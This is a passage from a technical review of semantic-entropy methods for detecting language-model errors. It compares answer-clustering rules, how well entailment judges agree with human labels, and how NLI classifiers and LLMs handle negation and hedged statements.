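The independence assumption is unrealistic in two ways. First, many sampled answers are identical, and a classifier gives identical texts the same verdict. Assuming that the judge always matches identical texts, if the ten answers have only three distinct wordings, two comparisons decide the result and the probability of a single cluster rises to 0.95², or 90%. Second, errors tend to involve particular answers. An oddly phrased answer may fail to match any of the others and end up alone in every ordering. The entropy is then wrong by 0.33,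 but shuffling the answers would not reveal the error.

False merges do less damage under the greedy procedure. Suppose five answers have one meaning and five have another. For simplicity, assume the judge wrongly matches a pair from different groups 2% of the time and makes no errors within a group. Each answer in the second group then has a 2% chance of joining the first group's cluster, so there is about a 10% chance that at least one does. When this happens, the result is usually clusters of six and four, whose entropy of 0.673 is close to the correct 0.693. The two groups would merge completely only if all five answers in the second group wrongly matched the first group's representative, which is extremely unlikely.

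### Using all the pairwise verdicts

A program that judges every pair can ignore the order of the answers. The simplest way is to treat each match as a link and put all answers connected by a chain of links into the same cluster, which graph theory calls a connected component. A stricter approach is to let an answer join a cluster only if it matches every member. A compromise is to require a match with at least half the members.

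The table compares these rules under the same assumptions about random errors, and on the BSkyB example with a perfect judge.

| An answer joins a cluster if it matches | Ten answers with one meaning stay together | Two groups of five merge completely | BSkyB example, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representative | 63% | Almost never | 0 or 0.673 |
| Any member, with linked clusters merged | Almost always | 40% | 0 |
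| At least half the members | 94% | Almost never | Depends on order |
| Every member | 10% | Almost never | 0.673 |

Connected components almost eliminate false splits under independent errors, because an answer that fails to match one member will match another. But a single false match between two groups merges them. Two groups of five have 25 pairs between them, so the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The entropy then falls from 0.69 to 0, and a model that is evenly divided appears certain. For detecting wrong answers, this is probably worse than a false split, which usually raises the entropy moderately. In the BSkyB example, "1998" links the two dates under the relaxed rule, so every order gives the worst result, an entropy of 0.

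*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) uses connected components to detect errors by models that answer questions about medical images. It links answers that entail each other and merges them with union-find, a standard algorithm that joins two groups whenever it finds a link between them. It clusters one baseline answer together with equal numbers of answers to the original image and to distorted versions of it. With ten of each, there are 21 answers. If eleven express one meaning and ten express another, there are 110 pairs between the groups, and a 2% false-match rate would merge the groups 89% of the time.

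HEDGE also has a contradiction filter to avoid merging opposites. Such a filter would add nothing to a three-label judge if it checked only one pair at a time, because a pair judged as entailment in both directions has no contradiction verdict. To stop a false chain, it would have to check for contradictions between other members of the two groups before the system merges them. Gautam and colleagues compare entailment-based clusters with clusters based on the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both versions use connected components, so the comparison does not show how merging linked answers affects the results.

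Requiring a match with every member has the opposite weakness. It prevents nearly all false merges, but only 10% of unanimous samples stay in one cluster, because all 45 pairs must match. The result can also depend on order. If A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, B ends up with whichever of the other two comes first. This changes the membership of the clusters but not their sizes, so the entropy stays the same. In the BSkyB example, the sizes are always six and four, although the year-only answers can end up with either date.

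Another option is to keep the greedy procedure, run it on many random orderings and average the entropies. A few hundred of the 3.6 million possible orderings of ten answers would give a stable average. Averaging makes the score reproducible but does not correct the errors behind it. In the BSkyB example, the average is 0.54, which no single ordering produces. With ten answers of one meaning and a 0.95 match rate, the average entropy is about 0.13, the same as the expected entropy from one random ordering. However, a single ordering gives a positive score to 37% of such questions, while averaging gives a smaller positive score to 90% of them. Averaging may therefore help to rank questions by uncertainty, but a cut-off would have to allow for scores above zero even when all the answers agree.

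### Averaging over members and revising the clusters

Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, argue that relying on one member makes it too easy for an unrelated answer to join a cluster. Their method compares a new answer with every member. For each pair, it takes the higher of the two entailment probabilities, so entailment in one direction is enough, and it averages these over the cluster. The answer then joins the cluster with the highest average, unless the score for starting a new cluster is higher still. That score is

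$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + |C|},$$

where $|C|$ is the current number of clusters and $\alpha$ is set to 0.5. The score is 0.33 when there is one cluster, 0.20 when there are two and 0.14 when there are three, so it becomes harder to start a new cluster as their number grows.

The method is based on the Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model in which customers arrive one at a time and each randomly joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Kaur and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities but always choose the most probable option, so the procedure is deterministic for a given order.

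The clusters still depend on the order of comparison. In the BSkyB example, suppose the entailment probability is 1 when a full date is paired with the year or with itself, and 0 when the two dates are paired. If the four 1 October answers come first and the four 2 October answers next, the first 2 October answer has an average of 0 with the existing cluster and starts a new one. But if the first three answers are "1 October 1998", "1998" and "2 October 1998", the third has an average of 0.5 with the other two, which exceeds the 0.33 threshold, so it joins them. If the remaining full dates alternate, all ten answers end up in one cluster. A check for contradictions would have kept the two dates apart, but the method doesn't include one.

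Kaur and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the original procedure with the question "What is 'The Old Lady of Threadneedle Street'?" The original procedure put "A nickname; what was it really?" in the same cluster as "Bank of England", while theirs separated them. Averaging is probably not the main reason, because the four earlier answers were three copies of "Bank of England" and one "The Bank of England". Comparing the nickname answer with all four gives little more information than comparing it with one. Some other difference between the two programs, such as the text they give the judge, may explain the result.

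In tests, the method improved detection of wrong answers. With length-adjusted probabilities and GPT-4 grading the answers, mean AUROC across two models rose from 0.853 to 0.880 on CoQA and from 0.952 to 0.958 on TriviaQA. But the method also replaced the strict rule with one-way entailment, and the experiments did not test this change separately from its averaging.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, instead form initial clusters and then revise them. They ask each question in three wordings and sample eight answers to each wording, 24 in total. The first stage groups identical answers, merges pairs whose embedding similarity is above 0.92, and then merges any remaining pairs that an NLI classifier scores highly enough.

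In the second stage, the program rechecks borderline pairs, whose entailment score is near the threshold of 0.8 and whose contradiction score is low. For each pair, it tries splitting or merging clusters and calculates the change in energy, a measure of how badly the clusters fit the pairwise scores. A pair in the same cluster has an energy of 1 − (0.3 × similarity + 0.7 × entailment), and a pair in different clusters has an energy of 1 − 0.7 × contradiction. The total energy is the average over all same-cluster pairs plus the average over all different-cluster pairs. The program accepts a change only if it lowers this total by more than 0.1.

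Unlike the greedy procedure, this second stage can undo an early mistake. Revising the clusters raised AUROC in each of six combinations of model and task, by between 0.005 and 0.022, averaging about 0.015. The first stage improved AUROC by an average of about 0.08 over ordinary semantic entropy clustering when both used the reworded questions, so most of the gain came from better initial matches. The revision is itself greedy, so its result may still depend on the order in which the program tries the borderline pairs. It also adds several thresholds and weights to choose.

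### Using one-way entailment in the score

Both the strict and the relaxed rule discard the direction of a one-way entailment, but Dong and colleagues use it in the score. They form clusters with the strict rule, then draw an arrow from one cluster to another if the first entails the second but not the reverse. A cluster with no arrow pointing to it is called a root and is one of the most specific answers in the sample. To each root's probability, they add the probability of every cluster reachable from it by following arrows. They then rescale these totals to sum to one and calculate their entropy, called implication graph entropy (IGE).

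The final score, logical graph uncertainty (LGU), also takes contradictions into account:

$$LGU = (1 + InS) \times IGE,$$

where $InS$ is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other.

In the BSkyB example, the two full dates are the roots, and each has an arrow to "1998". Each root has a probability of 0.4 and receives another 0.2 from the year-only answers, so both have 0.6 before rescaling and 0.5 afterwards. The IGE is log 2 = 0.693. Since the two dates contradict each other, $InS$ is 1 and the LGU is 1.386. In the original case, where the only answers are "1 October 1998" and "1998", the full date is the only root and the score is 0. The method no longer flags the correct answer as uncertain, but still detects a real disagreement about the date. With a perfect judge, neither result depends on order.

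The method still counts some compatible answers as disagreement. If a model describes Meitner only as "a physicist" or "an Austrian", each answer is a root. With equal numbers of each, the score is 0.693, even though both are true. Adding "an Austrian physicist" to the sample would reduce the score to 0, because that answer would become the only root.

Errors by the judge can have a large effect on the score. If the judge wrongly finds that "1 October 1998" entails "2 October 1998", the first date becomes the only root, and the score falls from 1.386 to 0. The method checks for contradictions only between roots, so a correct contradiction verdict in the other direction would not change the score. Intransitive verdicts can also produce a loop, in which A entails B, B entails C and C entails A, but none of the reverse entailments hold. A graph that consists only of such a loop has no roots,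 so its score is undefined. Dong and colleagues prove that true logical implication cannot produce these loops, but the proof does not cover a classifier's verdicts.

In their experiments, the largest improvement over semantic entropy was for Falcon-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, where AUROC rose from 0.681 to 0.752. One-way entailment alone raised it to 0.735, and the contradiction factor accounted for the rest. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, one-way entailment raised AUROC only from 0.655 to 0.658, and adding the contradiction factor brought it to 0.714. The new score's improvement therefore does not always come from handling specific and general answers better.

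LGU had a slightly lower AUROC than semantic entropy (0.739 versus 0.745) for a compressed version of Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, although Dong and colleagues, who reported the result, state that LGU never does worse. The difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 0.05 for each score, and so are many of LGU's improvements over semantic entropy.

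## How well judges agree with human labels

The calculations about order assumed that a judge correctly matches 95% of pairs with the same meaning. To measure real judges' accuracy, researchers have people decide which sampled answers mean the same thing, then count how often the judge agrees. Most results lie between 84% and 96%, but they come from different measures and different kinds of answers.

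### The first hand-labeled tests

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labeled 300 samples for each of their two datasets, using answers from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT model. DeBERTa-large agreed with the labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and 95.3% of the CoQA samples. That is 22 errors on TriviaQA and 14 on CoQA, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The CoQA figure comes from an appendix. The main text gives 95.5%, which is impossible with 300 samples because 286 correct verdicts make 95.3% and 287 make 95.7%.

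The judge was much less accurate when the answers were more random. At a temperature of 1.5 (temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words), it was right on only 61% of 100 hand-labeled verdicts for CoQA. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the supplied passage. It isn't clear that such answers have meanings to compare, so the human labels were probably less reliable too. An accuracy figure applies only to answers like those in the test, so the 61% figure is a poor guide to normal use, since semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5 and later papers mostly use 1.

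A year later, Farquhar and colleagues also compared judges with human raters, but they give the figures in the supplementary notes, not the main article. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers partly because it agreed well with the raters. For the biographies they preferred DeBERTa, despite its lower recall, because it gave the highest AUROC on the training data. The judge that best matches human raters is therefore not always the best at detecting errors, although the relaxed rule may have helped DeBERTa.

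### Why pair accuracy can mislead

The accuracy of a judge on pairs of answers depends on how many of the pairs have the same meaning. Let $s$ be that share, $r$ the proportion of same-meaning pairs that the judge matches, and $q$ the proportion of different-meaning pairs that it keeps apart. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,r + (1-s)\,q.$$

Suppose 90% of the pairs in a test have the same meaning. A judge that merges 94.8% of these pairs and none of the others has an accuracy of 95.3%. A judge that merges 99% of them but also wrongly merges 38% of the others has the same accuracy, but it would miss many of the disagreements that semantic entropy is supposed to detect.

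CoQA may well be this lopsided. The largest OPT model was right 82.3% of the time. Its ten answers to a question formed an average of 1.27 clusters when it was right and 1.77 when it was wrong, or 1.36 overall. If no question had more than two clusters, 64% of questions would have just one. A judge that labeled every pair equivalent would then be right between 80% and 93% of the time, depending on how evenly the answers to the other questions were split between the two clusters.

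On TriviaQA, the overall average was 2.88 clusters, so more of the pairs had different meanings. The higher accuracy on CoQA may be due only to this difference. Kuhn and colleagues don't report the balance of their hand-labeled samples or separate rates for false splits and false merges, but they released the labels, so anyone can calculate these figures.

Pair accuracy also doesn't determine how accurate the clusters are. In each row of this table, the judge's clusters are wrong about 9 of the 45 pairs, so the accuracy is always 80%:

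| True clusters | Judge's clusters | True entropy | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 6 and 4, with one answer misplaced | 0.69 | 0.67 |

In the first row a confident model appears somewhat uncertain, in the second a disagreement disappears, and in the third the error hardly matters.

The 2023 test measured accuracy on isolated pairs, which is even less directly related to the entropy because errors accumulate over the comparisons. If a judge matched 92.7% of same-meaning pairs and its errors were independent, it would wrongly split about half of all sets of ten differently worded answers with the same meaning.

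### Three ways to compare clusterings

A more direct test is to have a person sort all the answers to a question into groups and compare these groups with the judge's clusters. McCabe and colleagues did this with three measures. Two of them count pairs of answers:

| | Person puts the pair together | Person keeps the pair apart |
|---|---|---|
| Judge puts the pair together | $a$ | $b$ |
| Judge keeps the pair apart | $c$ | $d$ |

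Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the person and the judge treat alike:

$$PA = \frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d}.$$

The Fowlkes–Mallows index leaves out $d$, the pairs that both keep apart:

$$FMI = \frac{a}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)}}.$$

The agreement score is the geometric mean of the share of the judge's matches that are right and the share of the person's matches that the judge found.

Normalized mutual information works with the clusters instead of the pairs. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much an answer's cluster in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in the other. In its usual form, the normalized version divides this by the average entropy of the two groupings:

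$$NMI = \frac{2\,I(J;P)}{H(J)+H(P)},$$

where $J$ is the judge's grouping, $P$ is the person's and $H$ is entropy. All three measures equal 1 when the groupings are identical.

In the example with six answers for Paris, three for Lyon and one for Marseille, the correct entropy is 0.90. The measures rate four wrong groupings as follows:

| Judge's grouping | PA | FMI | NMI | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
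| Splits Paris into 4 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| Merges Lyon with Marseille | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Puts all ten together | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps all ten apart | 0.60 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.30 |

The last two rows show what a judge can score without distinguishing any meanings. A judge that matches every answer with every other gets a Fowlkes–Mallows index of 0.63, and one that keeps every answer apart gets a normalized mutual information of 0.56. None of the measures corrects for this, so a score means little unless it is compared with what such judges get on the same answers.

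### Results on POTATO

For their test, McCabe and colleagues created a small dataset called POTATO (Plethora Of accepTable cATegOries). They asked GPT-4-turbo for questions that request a single answer but have several correct ones, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A human annotator estimated how many correct answers each question had, then removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer, which left 131 questions. The question with the most correct answers, 722, asked for a piece of classical music by Beethoven.

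GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning. This produced labels for 13,100 answers and, indirectly, for about 650,000 pairs. Sorting also guarantees transitive labels, which judging each pair separately would not.

One judge was GPT-4o-mini, with the prompt that Farquhar and colleagues had used for GPT-3.5. The other was an NLI classifier based on DeBERTaV3, which read the answers without the question. For comparison, the paper also grouped the answers by the similarity of their embeddings, using DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying within a chosen radius of each other, and a variant called HDBSCAN that does not need a fixed radius. The scores below are averages over the questions for which the annotator found more than one meaning among the answers:

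| Method | PA | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Mutual entailment, DeBERTaV3 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The two entailment judges have nearly the same pairwise agreement, but GPT-4o-mini has higher normalized mutual information, most likely because it handles rare meanings better. Large clusters dominate the pair counts, because a cluster of 80 answers contains 3,160 pairs. Suppose 80 of 100 answers have one meaning and the other 20 all have different meanings. A judge that wrongly merges those 20 lowers the entropy from 1.10 to 0.50, yet it still has a pairwise agreement of 0.96 and a Fowlkes–Mallows index of 0.97. Its normalized mutual information is only 0.63. Normalized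 mutual information is therefore the best of the three scores for checking whether a judge preserves the variety that semantic entropy measures.

With DBSCAN, a wider radius merges more answers. At a radius of 0.15, normalized mutual information falls to 0.27, so the clusters have lost most of the distinctions that the annotator made, but the Fowlkes–Mallows index is still 0.79, just 0.05 below that of the entailment judges.

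Grouping embeddings with DBSCAN at a radius of 0.05 did about as well as entailment with GPT-4o-mini, without needing any entailment verdicts. McCabe and colleagues conclude that entailment agrees best with the annotator by most measures. They are right, but the margins are between 0.01 and 0.03. The comparison slightly favours DBSCAN because a good radius can be identified only after seeing the scores, and someone with a new dataset would have to guess it.

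McCabe and colleagues also report scores for questions where the annotator put all 100 answers in one group. Pairwise agreement was 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.89 for DeBERTaV3. This would suggest that DeBERTaV3 makes fewer false splits, but the scores are hard to trust. If there is only one meaning, a wider DBSCAN radius should normally improve agreement by merging more answers, but DBSCAN's normalized mutual information falls from 0.65 at a radius of 0.05 to 0.25 at 0.15. Perhaps some questions with several meanings ended up in this set.

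McCabe and colleagues used the classifier for the rest of their paper because it was cheaper and had similar scores. They describe a version that also takes the question as input but give no agreement scores for it, so the test doesn't show whether including the question helps. Including it may matter less for POTATO than elsewhere, because the questions mostly ask for names, and a name usually refers to the same thing with or without the question.

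### What one annotator leaves uncertain

Only one person labeled POTATO, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. For the Beethoven question, "Symphony No. 9" and "the Choral Symphony" are clearly the same work, but "Ode to Joy" is the theme of its last movement, and annotators might disagree about whether to count it as the same answer. If 30 of the 100 answers were "Symphony No. 9" and 20 were "Ode to Joy", that decision would change the labels of 600 of the 4,950 pairs, or 12%. For comparison, pairwise agreement fell short of perfect by 15% to 16% on average.

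Neither the 2023 accuracy figures nor the POTATO scores include a comparison between two human annotators, which would have shown how high a judge could reasonably be expected to score. If two people agreed on 86% of pairs, a judge with 85% would be about as good as a person, but if they agreed on 99%, the judge would be making many real errors. The POTATO averages also have no margins of error, so the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is not meaningful, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.64 is uncertain.

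### Pairs that should match by construction

Labels can also come from creating pairs whose meaning is supposedly known. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, studied whether asking language models to write in clipped, telegraphic English saves money and how it affects their answers. They used mutual entailment to compare each clipped response with the model's normal response to the same question. Their main judge was the same DeBERTaV3 classifier that McCabe and colleagues had used.

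To check the judge, they removed certain kinds of words from texts and tested whether it still matched the shortened text with the original. They did this for 70 pairs at each of three levels, and counted every failure to match as a false split. The examples apply their rules to "The museum did not open in 1998":

| Words kept | Example | False splits |
|---|---|---|
| All except articles, prepositions, conjunctions, modal verbs and a few others | museum did not open 1998 | 2.9% |
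| Nouns, verbs and numbers | museum did open 1998 | 28.6% |
| Nouns and numbers | museum 1998 | 50% |

These pairs need not be equivalent, as the example shows. Keeping only nouns, verbs and numbers deletes "not", which reverses the meaning, and "museum 1998" makes no claim. A judge is right not to match these with the original. Adeyemi and colleagues treat all the pairs as equivalent by construction and conclude that the judge is reliable only at the lightest level. The figures of 28.6% and 50% therefore combine judging errors with changes in meaning, and are better read as upper limits on the judge's false-split rate for such text.

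The 2.9% figure is more believable, but it comes from two failures in 70 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 10%. The test also contains no pairs with different meanings, so a judge that labeled every pair as equivalent would have a false-split rate of zero.

### Replacing the judge on the same responses

The main finding of *CAVEWOMAN* is that 51.9% of the lightly clipped responses from six models were correct but did not match the model's normal response. Adeyemi and colleagues repeated the comparison with other judges and measures:

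| Test of whether the two responses match | Correct but not matching |
|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, DeBERTa-large | 49.5% |
| Mutual entailment, multilingual DeBERTa | 50.2% |
| Mutual entailment, DeBERTaV3 (main judge) | 51.9% |
| Mutual entailment, BART-large | 56.1% |
| Entailment in one direction, DeBERTaV3 | 47.4% |
| Average entailment probability above 0.5, DeBERTaV3 | 41.2% |
| MiniCheck, a model that checks factual support | 54.0% |
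| Recovery of the content by question answering | 60.5% |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) of at least 0.3 | 55.9% |
| Word overlap allowing for paraphrase (METEOR) of at least 0.3 | 81.9% |
| Trained similarity scores (two models) | 87.2% and 87.6% |

The four entailment classifiers give similar rates, between 49.5% and 56.1%. The rates for the similarity measures vary much more, partly because each measure's rate depends on its cut-off.

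DeBERTaV3 and BART-large rejected pairs at similar rates, but on these texts they agreed on only 60.3% of pairs. That is only slightly more than the roughly half expected if each had rejected pairs at random at its own rate. Both rejected 45.7% of pairs, so if these figures cover the same pairs, both accepted just 14.6% and they disagreed on the remaining 39.7%. Adeyemi and colleagues present BART-large as supporting their main result. It does support the overall rate, but clustering depends on the verdicts for individual pairs.

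The responses are much harder to compare than short answers to trivia questions, because the normal ones reason step by step in full sentences while the clipped ones may contain little more than the answer. In one example, a model was asked whether a Harry Potter attraction was a roller coaster. Its normal response cited a passage describing an indoor steel roller coaster at Universal Studios Florida, and its clipped response was just "Yes." The judge did not match them, which was correct under the strict rule because "Yes" does not entail that the passage describes the ride that way.

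Differences in length could explain many such mismatches. To test this, Adeyemi and colleagues cut each normal response to the length of the clipped one and compared them again. The share of correct but non-matching responses rose from 51.9% to 80.4%, which they take as evidence that length is not the explanation. But the models had to put the final answer on the last line, so cutting the end of a response usually removes its conclusion. The two texts would then match less often even if length had caused all the original mismatches.

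When the judge checked only whether the clipped response entailed the correct answer, 11.4% failed. Changing what the judge compares therefore made a far larger difference than changing the entailment classifier. This matters for semantic entropy when the sampled answers include reasoning. Responses can reach the same conclusion through different reasoning, and under the strict rule even a perfect judge would put them in separate clusters. Extracting the final answers before clustering would avoid this.

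## Tests of judges on negation, hedging and refusals

A judge can agree with people on 90% of ordinary pairs and still fail on nearly every pair containing "not", if such pairs are rare in the test. Researchers look for these failures with challenge sets, which contain only cases chosen to provoke one kind of error. Most challenge sets test language models in general rather than judges of sampled answers. A very poor score on them therefore doesn't always mean worse clusters, and some milder weaknesses could change the entropy completely.

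### Why classifiers misread "not"

NLI classifiers learn some of their mistakes about negation from the way people wrote the training data. For MNLI and the older SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one definitely false. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate the original. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of the contradiction label. They also trained a simple classifier that read only the second sentence of each pair. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MNLI pairs, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

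*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example in which every training pair with the phrase "nobody is" had the contradiction label. Entailments with negation words are scarce. In the MNLI training split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), 1,521 of 206,175 pairs (0.7%) were entailments with one of the four negation words that Gururangan and colleagues had identified, which do not include "not".

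Word overlap pulls classifiers toward entailment instead. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, argued that a classifier can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence entails any sentence made up of its own words. They found 2,158 training pairs that support this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence has a negation and the second does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can label these pairs correctly with another shortcut, by choosing contradiction whenever only the first sentence has a negation.

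Together, these shortcuts may let a classifier with no real grasp of negation separate a statement from its simple denial. Suppose the judge compares "The museum opened in 1998" with "The museum did not open in 1998". If the negative sentence comes first, the pair resembles "I don't care" and "I care". If it comes second, the negation is itself a sign of contradiction. The same shortcuts would wrongly separate "Everyone died" from "Nobody survived", which mean the same thing although only one has a negation word.

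Checking both directions does not protect against the overlap shortcut when two answers contain the same words in a different order. McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS from sentence templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of its 30,000 pairs. BERT failed on every pair like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A judge with this weakness would find entailment both ways between "France beat Brazil" and "Brazil beat France" and put them in one cluster. This result is from 2019, and newer classifiers probably do better.

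### Challenge sets for negation

In 2020, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each of three NLI datasets and added a negation to the main verb of the first sentence, the second or both. They then labeled the 4,500 new pairs by hand. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, ran several classifiers on them, including RoBERTa-large, which is about the same size as DeBERTa-large:

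| Classifier | SNLI, original pairs | SNLI, negated pairs | MNLI, original pairs | MNLI, negated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.9% | 44.8% | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 56.0% | 90.6% | 69.9% |

Some of the original pairs already contained negations, and RoBERTa-large was just as accurate on those, at 93.1% for SNLI and 90.7% for MNLI. In most of them, the negation could be deleted without changing the label. High accuracy on MNLI, such as the 91% that Microsoft reports for DeBERTa-large, is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands "not". Accuracy did not drop on pairs from the third dataset, RTE, where RoBERTa-large scored 83.4% before the change and 84.7% after it.

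She, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *ScoNe*, tested whether models know which part of a sentence a negation affects. Falling off a racehorse entails falling off a horse. With "not", the entailment is reversed: if the cowboy did not fall off a horse, he did not fall off a racehorse. Each of the 1,202 items has six versions, with up to two negations that may or may not affect the key words. She and colleagues tested a DeBERTaV3-base classifier trained on MNLI and two other NLI datasets:

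| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No negation | 82.0% |
| One negation, which does not affect the key words | 86.0% |
| Two negations, neither of which affects them | 81.5% |
| Two negations, which cancel out | 91.0% |
| One negation, which affects them | 5.0% |
| Two negations, only one of which affects them | 5.0% |

A score of 5% means the classifier nearly always got the direction of entailment wrong, as it would if it ignored the negation. After training on examples of these types, it scored 100% on every version. The architecture can therefore learn the rule, but it did not learn it from the standard training data.

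This error does no harm to clustering under the strict rule. Entailment between the two sentences about the cowboy holds in only one direction, so a judge that reverses the direction still finds no mutual entailment and correctly keeps the answers apart. The error does matter for the method of Dong and colleagues, which uses the direction of entailment in its score, because it would make the more general answer look like the more specific one.

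Other kinds of negation may be harder. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) covers negations that apply to only part of a clause. Its hardest cases combine a negation with a quantifier (a word such as "all"), as in the difference between "not all of them survived" and "none of them survived". The models also predicted entailment more often when the second sentence had no negation. Their verdicts could therefore depend on which answer came second, and under the strict rule, missing entailment in one direction is enough to split a pair.

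Early prompted models had similar trouble. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested models up to InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on the negated pairs from Hossain and colleagues. Larger models were hardly any better, even when the prompt warned them that the task involved negation. On *ScoNe*, InstructGPT with its best prompt was right 82% of the time overall, compared with 66% for a program that ignores negation. But its accuracy was 69% when a single negation affected the key words, and 43% when a second, irrelevant negation was added.

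### What a negation error does to the entropy

Suppose a model gives ten answers to "Did the museum open in 1998?", five asserting that it did and five denying it. The entropy should be log 2, or 0.693. If the judge ignores "not", it groups every denial with the assertions and the entropy is 0, so the model looks certain even though its answers are evenly split.

Such a complete merge would be extremely unlikely if the judge's errors were independent, but negation errors are correlated. The same word causes the same error each time, so if one denial matches, the other four probably will too. Neither shuffling the answers nor combining the verdicts on all 45 pairs would reveal the problem.

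A judge can also overreact to negation, which makes the entropy too high. Five answers of "Everyone died" and five of "Nobody survived" should have an entropy of 0, but a judge that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction produces 0.693. A user would then distrust a consistent answer, which is usually less serious than trusting a model that contradicts itself half the time.

### Negation in current models

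The classifier results still matter because many researchers use DeBERTa judges trained on standard NLI data. The InstructGPT results are mainly of historical interest. The problem has not fully disappeared in newer models, although recent tests mostly measure how these models answer questions rather than how they compare answers.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions of the same questions. A correct answer to the original question is wrong for the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, and six open models in 37% to 71%. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model may treat the "not"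 as a slip. The results are a concern for entailment judges mainly when the question itself contains a negation, because the judge usually reads the question along with the answers.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open models such as Llama 3.1 8B have internal components that process negation correctly, but that attention in later layers favours simple shortcuts. Disabling the parts responsible for the shortcuts greatly improved accuracy. As with *ScoNe*, the models seem able to handle negation but often fail to.

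Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) ran a test closer to a judge's task in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models short premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, mostly with reasoning turned off. Accuracy was 68% for questions beginning "Does it follow that" and 29% for "Does it not follow that". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 18% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". This is partly because, in English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the answer yes. The prompt that Farquhar and colleagues gave their judge avoids this problem because it asks whether one answer entails the other, without a negation.

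### Hedged answers

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "allegedly". "Mike allegedly worked all night" does not entail that he worked all night, so the right label is neutral. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, added nine such adverbs to each of 100 sentences and asked models whether the plain sentence followed:

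| Judge | Entailment | Neutral (correct) | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 77.6% | 4.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0301) | 79.9% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 89.9% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4 (version 0613) | 61.0% | 38.0% | 1.0% |
| People, by majority vote on a sample | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An earlier version of GPT-4 did better, getting 70% correct. Farquhar and colleagues used a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge sentence-length answers. If that version had the same weakness, it would often have put hedged and plain answers in the same cluster.

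Basmov and colleagues also placed sentences after phrases such as "I think", "I hope" and "I suspect", which cancel the entailment. For example, "I hope the princess has had her baby" does not entail that anyone has had a baby. On such sentences, GPT-4 still chose entailment 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 57% of the time with the canceling phrase and 53% without it. Word overlap does not seem to cause these errors, because the phrase reduces overlap and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not rely much on overlap in a separate check with part of HANS. Asking the model to reason step by step made it choose neutral more often whether or not neutral was correct, so some scores improved and others fell.

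Newer models appear to do better. Hasan and colleagues included the inference from "probably" to "certain", which is invalid. The models they tested were right on 68% of these questions overall, and on about 85% of those without a negation, assuming that half were negated. This test may be easier than judging sampled answers, because the word "certain" draws attention to the difference, while a sampled answer usually just states the claim. The models were right only about half the time on the inference from "might" to "probably", which is also invalid, even when the questions had no negation.

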